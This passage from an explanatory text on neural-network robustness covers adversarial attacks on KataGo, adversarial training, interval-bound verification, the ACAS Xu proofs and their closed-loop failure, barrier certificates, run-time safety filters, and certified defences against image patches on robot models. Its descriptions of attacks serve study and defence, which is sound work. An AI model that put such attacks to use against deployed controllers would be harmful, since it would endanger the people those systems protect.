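In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents KataGo from recapturing. The other adversaries still surrounded a ring of stones, but varied its size and the shape of the group inside it. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against. The networks apparently learned to handle particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general.

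The defences made attacks harder. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits, while one of the new adversaries won only 4% at the same number of visits against the program with nine rounds of training. Each improved version of KataGo also learned to beat the adversary it had just practised against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it attacked.

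Tseng and colleagues think training on a much larger collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so it would help to find varied attacks with less computation. Adversarial training may also work better when the attacker is more restricted. A freshly trained adversary limited to small disturbances could not make ANYmal's retrained competition controller fall.

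### Bounding every possible output

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe. A proof requires limits that the output stays within for every permitted input. Interval arithmetic finds such limits by calculating a lowest and highest possible value for each quantity in the network, layer by layer.

Most of the calculation is simple. If a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 2 and 3, then a + b is between 2 and 4, and a − b is between −3 and −1. Many networks also use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For an input between −1 and 2, its output is between 0 and 2.

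These bounds are always valid but often much too wide. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1.

The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a range from 0 to 1, so it gives their difference bounds of 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are too wide because the method doesn't account for both terms being the same number. Bounds widen in a similar way throughout a network because its neurons share inputs, and each layer passes the excess width to the next.

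If the bound stays within the safety limit, the network is safe for all these inputs. If it doesn't, we can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose.

One remedy is to divide the inputs into smaller ranges. If x is between 0 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 1, the bound on y shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. But halving the range of every input produces 2ⁿ cases for n inputs, which is 32 for 5 inputs and more than 10¹⁶⁰ for the 541 laser distances of the follow network.

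Another remedy is to keep formulas instead of ranges. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so ReLU(x) − x is 0. But when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, an exact method has to consider both possibilities, so 300 such ReLUs can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Algorithms can rule out most of them, but Lechner and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

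Developers can also train a network to have narrow interval bounds, as the robot's designers did with the follow network. This training penalises the calculated bound instead of the true worst case. The follow network may therefore have lost some of its accuracy to changes that made it easier to analyse but no safer.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test case for verifying neural networks. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. An early design stored this advice in a very large table, which researchers compressed into 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network has only five inputs, describing the position, direction and speed of the two aircraft.

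Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an exact verification program in *Reluplex* and used it to check these networks. One requirement was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved that most of the networks meet this requirement for every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, which testing could not have established.

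This proof covers a single output of the network at a single moment, but avoiding a collision depends on the closed loop, in which each output affects the aircraft's motion and so the network's later inputs. Suppose a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is ahead, but alternates between left and right. It meets the requirement at every step, yet the aircraft flies almost straight on and may hit the other one.

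Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier situations could lead to them. They assumed conditions that favored the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Even under these conditions, they found starting positions from which the networks' advice led to a collision. This finding applies to the networks built from an early prototype, not to every version of ACAS Xu.

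Working forwards from a set of starting states to the states the system could reach next also gives loose bounds. Suppose a controller halves an error x at every step, so that new x = x − 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, because it treats x and 0.5x as unrelated. After ten steps, the calculated range is about −58 to 58, while the true error is at most 0.001 in size. Methods that track how the quantities depend on each other give tighter bounds but need more computation.

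### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate proves something about the closed loop without following it through every step. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at least 0 for every permitted start and negative for every forbidden state. It must also satisfy

if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(f(x, π(x))) ≥ 0.

If the system can't leave the region where B ≥ 0 in one step, it can never leave it, however long the rollout.

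The lane-keeping car provides a complete example. Let it drive at 20 metres per second with 30 commands a second, and let the policy steer by the rule used earlier, u = −0.01·d − 0.2·ψ. Define

q = d + 10ψ,

which is how far off centre the car would be after another 10 metres in its present direction. Substituting the steering rule into the two equations of motion gives

new d = (14/15)·d + (1/15)·q

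new q = (14/15)·q

The new d is a weighted average of the old d and q. If both are within one metre of zero, d stays within one metre and q shrinks, so B = 1 − max(|d|, |q|) works as a barrier certificate. Any car that starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |q| ≤ 1 stays within a metre of the centre forever.

A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system also settles at the target. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Here V = |d| + 2|q| works, because the equations make it shrink by at least a thirtieth per step. After one second, V is at most 36% of its starting value.

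Such proofs can allow for limited disturbances. If gusts also turn the car by up to 0.38 degrees per step, they add at most 1/15 to q, which is exactly how much q shrinks at the edge of the region. The one-metre limit still holds, though the car may no longer settle in the centre.

We can't simplify the equations like this when a neural network replaces the steering rule. Lechner and colleagues describe a method in which a learner proposes a certificate and a verification program checks it. The program takes the place of the attack in adversarial training, and states that break the condition can become training examples for the next proposal.

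The check has to cover every state in the region, usually by dividing the region into small boxes. With 100 divisions per variable, the car's two variables produce 10,000 boxes. The joint angles of a robot with 12 joints would produce 10²⁴, without counting its speeds or camera images.

### Checking each action before it is carried out

A run-time safety filter checks each command from the policy and changes it only if necessary. A filter that uses a barrier certificate B chooses, from the actions that keep B at or above 0, the one closest to the policy's command.

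Suppose the car is 0.6 metres off centre and its heading is 0.03 radians further outwards, so q = 0.9. A steering command u then gives new q = 0.92 + 6.67u, which stays at or below 1 only if u is at most 0.012. If the policy outputs 0.02, the filter reduces it to 0.012, but it leaves an output of 0.01 unchanged. The next d doesn't depend on this command, so the filter needs no other check to keep the car within a metre of the centre.

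This arrangement doesn't require anyone to analyse the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. But the filter needs the values of d and ψ. If another network estimates them from camera images, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

A filter can also be learned when no model of the physics is available. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), Xiong, Eappen and colleagues searched near the states of safe simulated runs for slightly different states from which the controller would fail. They used these states to train a detector and a fallback policy that takes over when the detector raises an alarm. The fallback prevented 82.6% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the controller, and 96.4% for a simulated F-16 fighter jet. These are test results, and neither the detector nor the fallback has been formally verified.

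*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) checks a VLA model's camera input against the robot's own joint measurements, which a patch on the table can't alter. This could help against patches that imitate a robot arm. The check requires no retraining, but it relies on the joint measurements being trustworthy.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, go further and prove a property of complete VLA rollouts. They assume that an attacker controls one region of the camera image, up to a fixed size, and can put anything there. Their program has a set of masks, at least one of which would cover the whole patch wherever it is. Each time the model plans a chunk of actions, the program works like this:

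1. It hides one part of the image with a mask and records the actions the model plans.
2. It keeps that mask and adds each of the other masks in turn, recording the model's actions each time.
3. If all these actions are close enough to those from step 1, the robot carries out the actions from step 1. Otherwise the program starts again with a different first mask.

One of the masks in step 2 must have covered the patch, so the patch can't have influenced the actions planned with that mask. The robot's actions are close to those planned actions, whatever the patch looks like. If every chunk in a rollout passes, the whole rollout has a certificate.

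The method only needs to run the model, so it can handle networks far too large for exact verification. But with 25 masks, one chunk could require about 650 runs of the model, although the program stops early when it can. If no mask passes, the robot still acts, but without a certificate.

A certified rollout can also fail, because the certificate shows only that its actions resemble those the model would plan with the patch hidden, and the model might plan badly with two masks over the image. Lu and colleagues prove that a certified rollout will complete its task if the model can also complete it with any two masks in place. The proof doesn't cover a spotlight that changes the whole image, like the one used against SmolVLA.

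### What the proofs assume

A proof about the closed loop applies to the equations that model it, and the real machine may behave differently. The algebra in the lane-keeping proof is correct, but the equations leave out the limits of the tyres. The permitted states include a car one metre left of centre that points back towards the centre at 11 degrees. To straighten the car, the steering rule sets a turn with a radius of 33 metres, which at 72 km/h means a sideways acceleration of 12 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres can provide perhaps 8 on a dry road and 3 on snow. On snow, the car would move at least 2.7 metres sideways before it straightened up, which would put it at least 1.7 metres right of centre.

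The proof also assumes that the policy receives the true distance and heading. A camera turned by 3 degrees would make the car settle 1.05 metres off centre, outside the region it was proved never to leave. Designers can include sensor errors up to a stated size in the proof, but then the steering rule has to work for all of them, and someone has to make sure that real errors stay within the limit.

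Finally, a proof covers only the specification. A car proven to stay within a metre of the centre line can still drive into a stationary lorry. Lechner and colleagues' certified networks never drive forwards when a scan shows an obstacle just ahead, but their specification allows reversing, so a robot that meets the specification could still back into someone.
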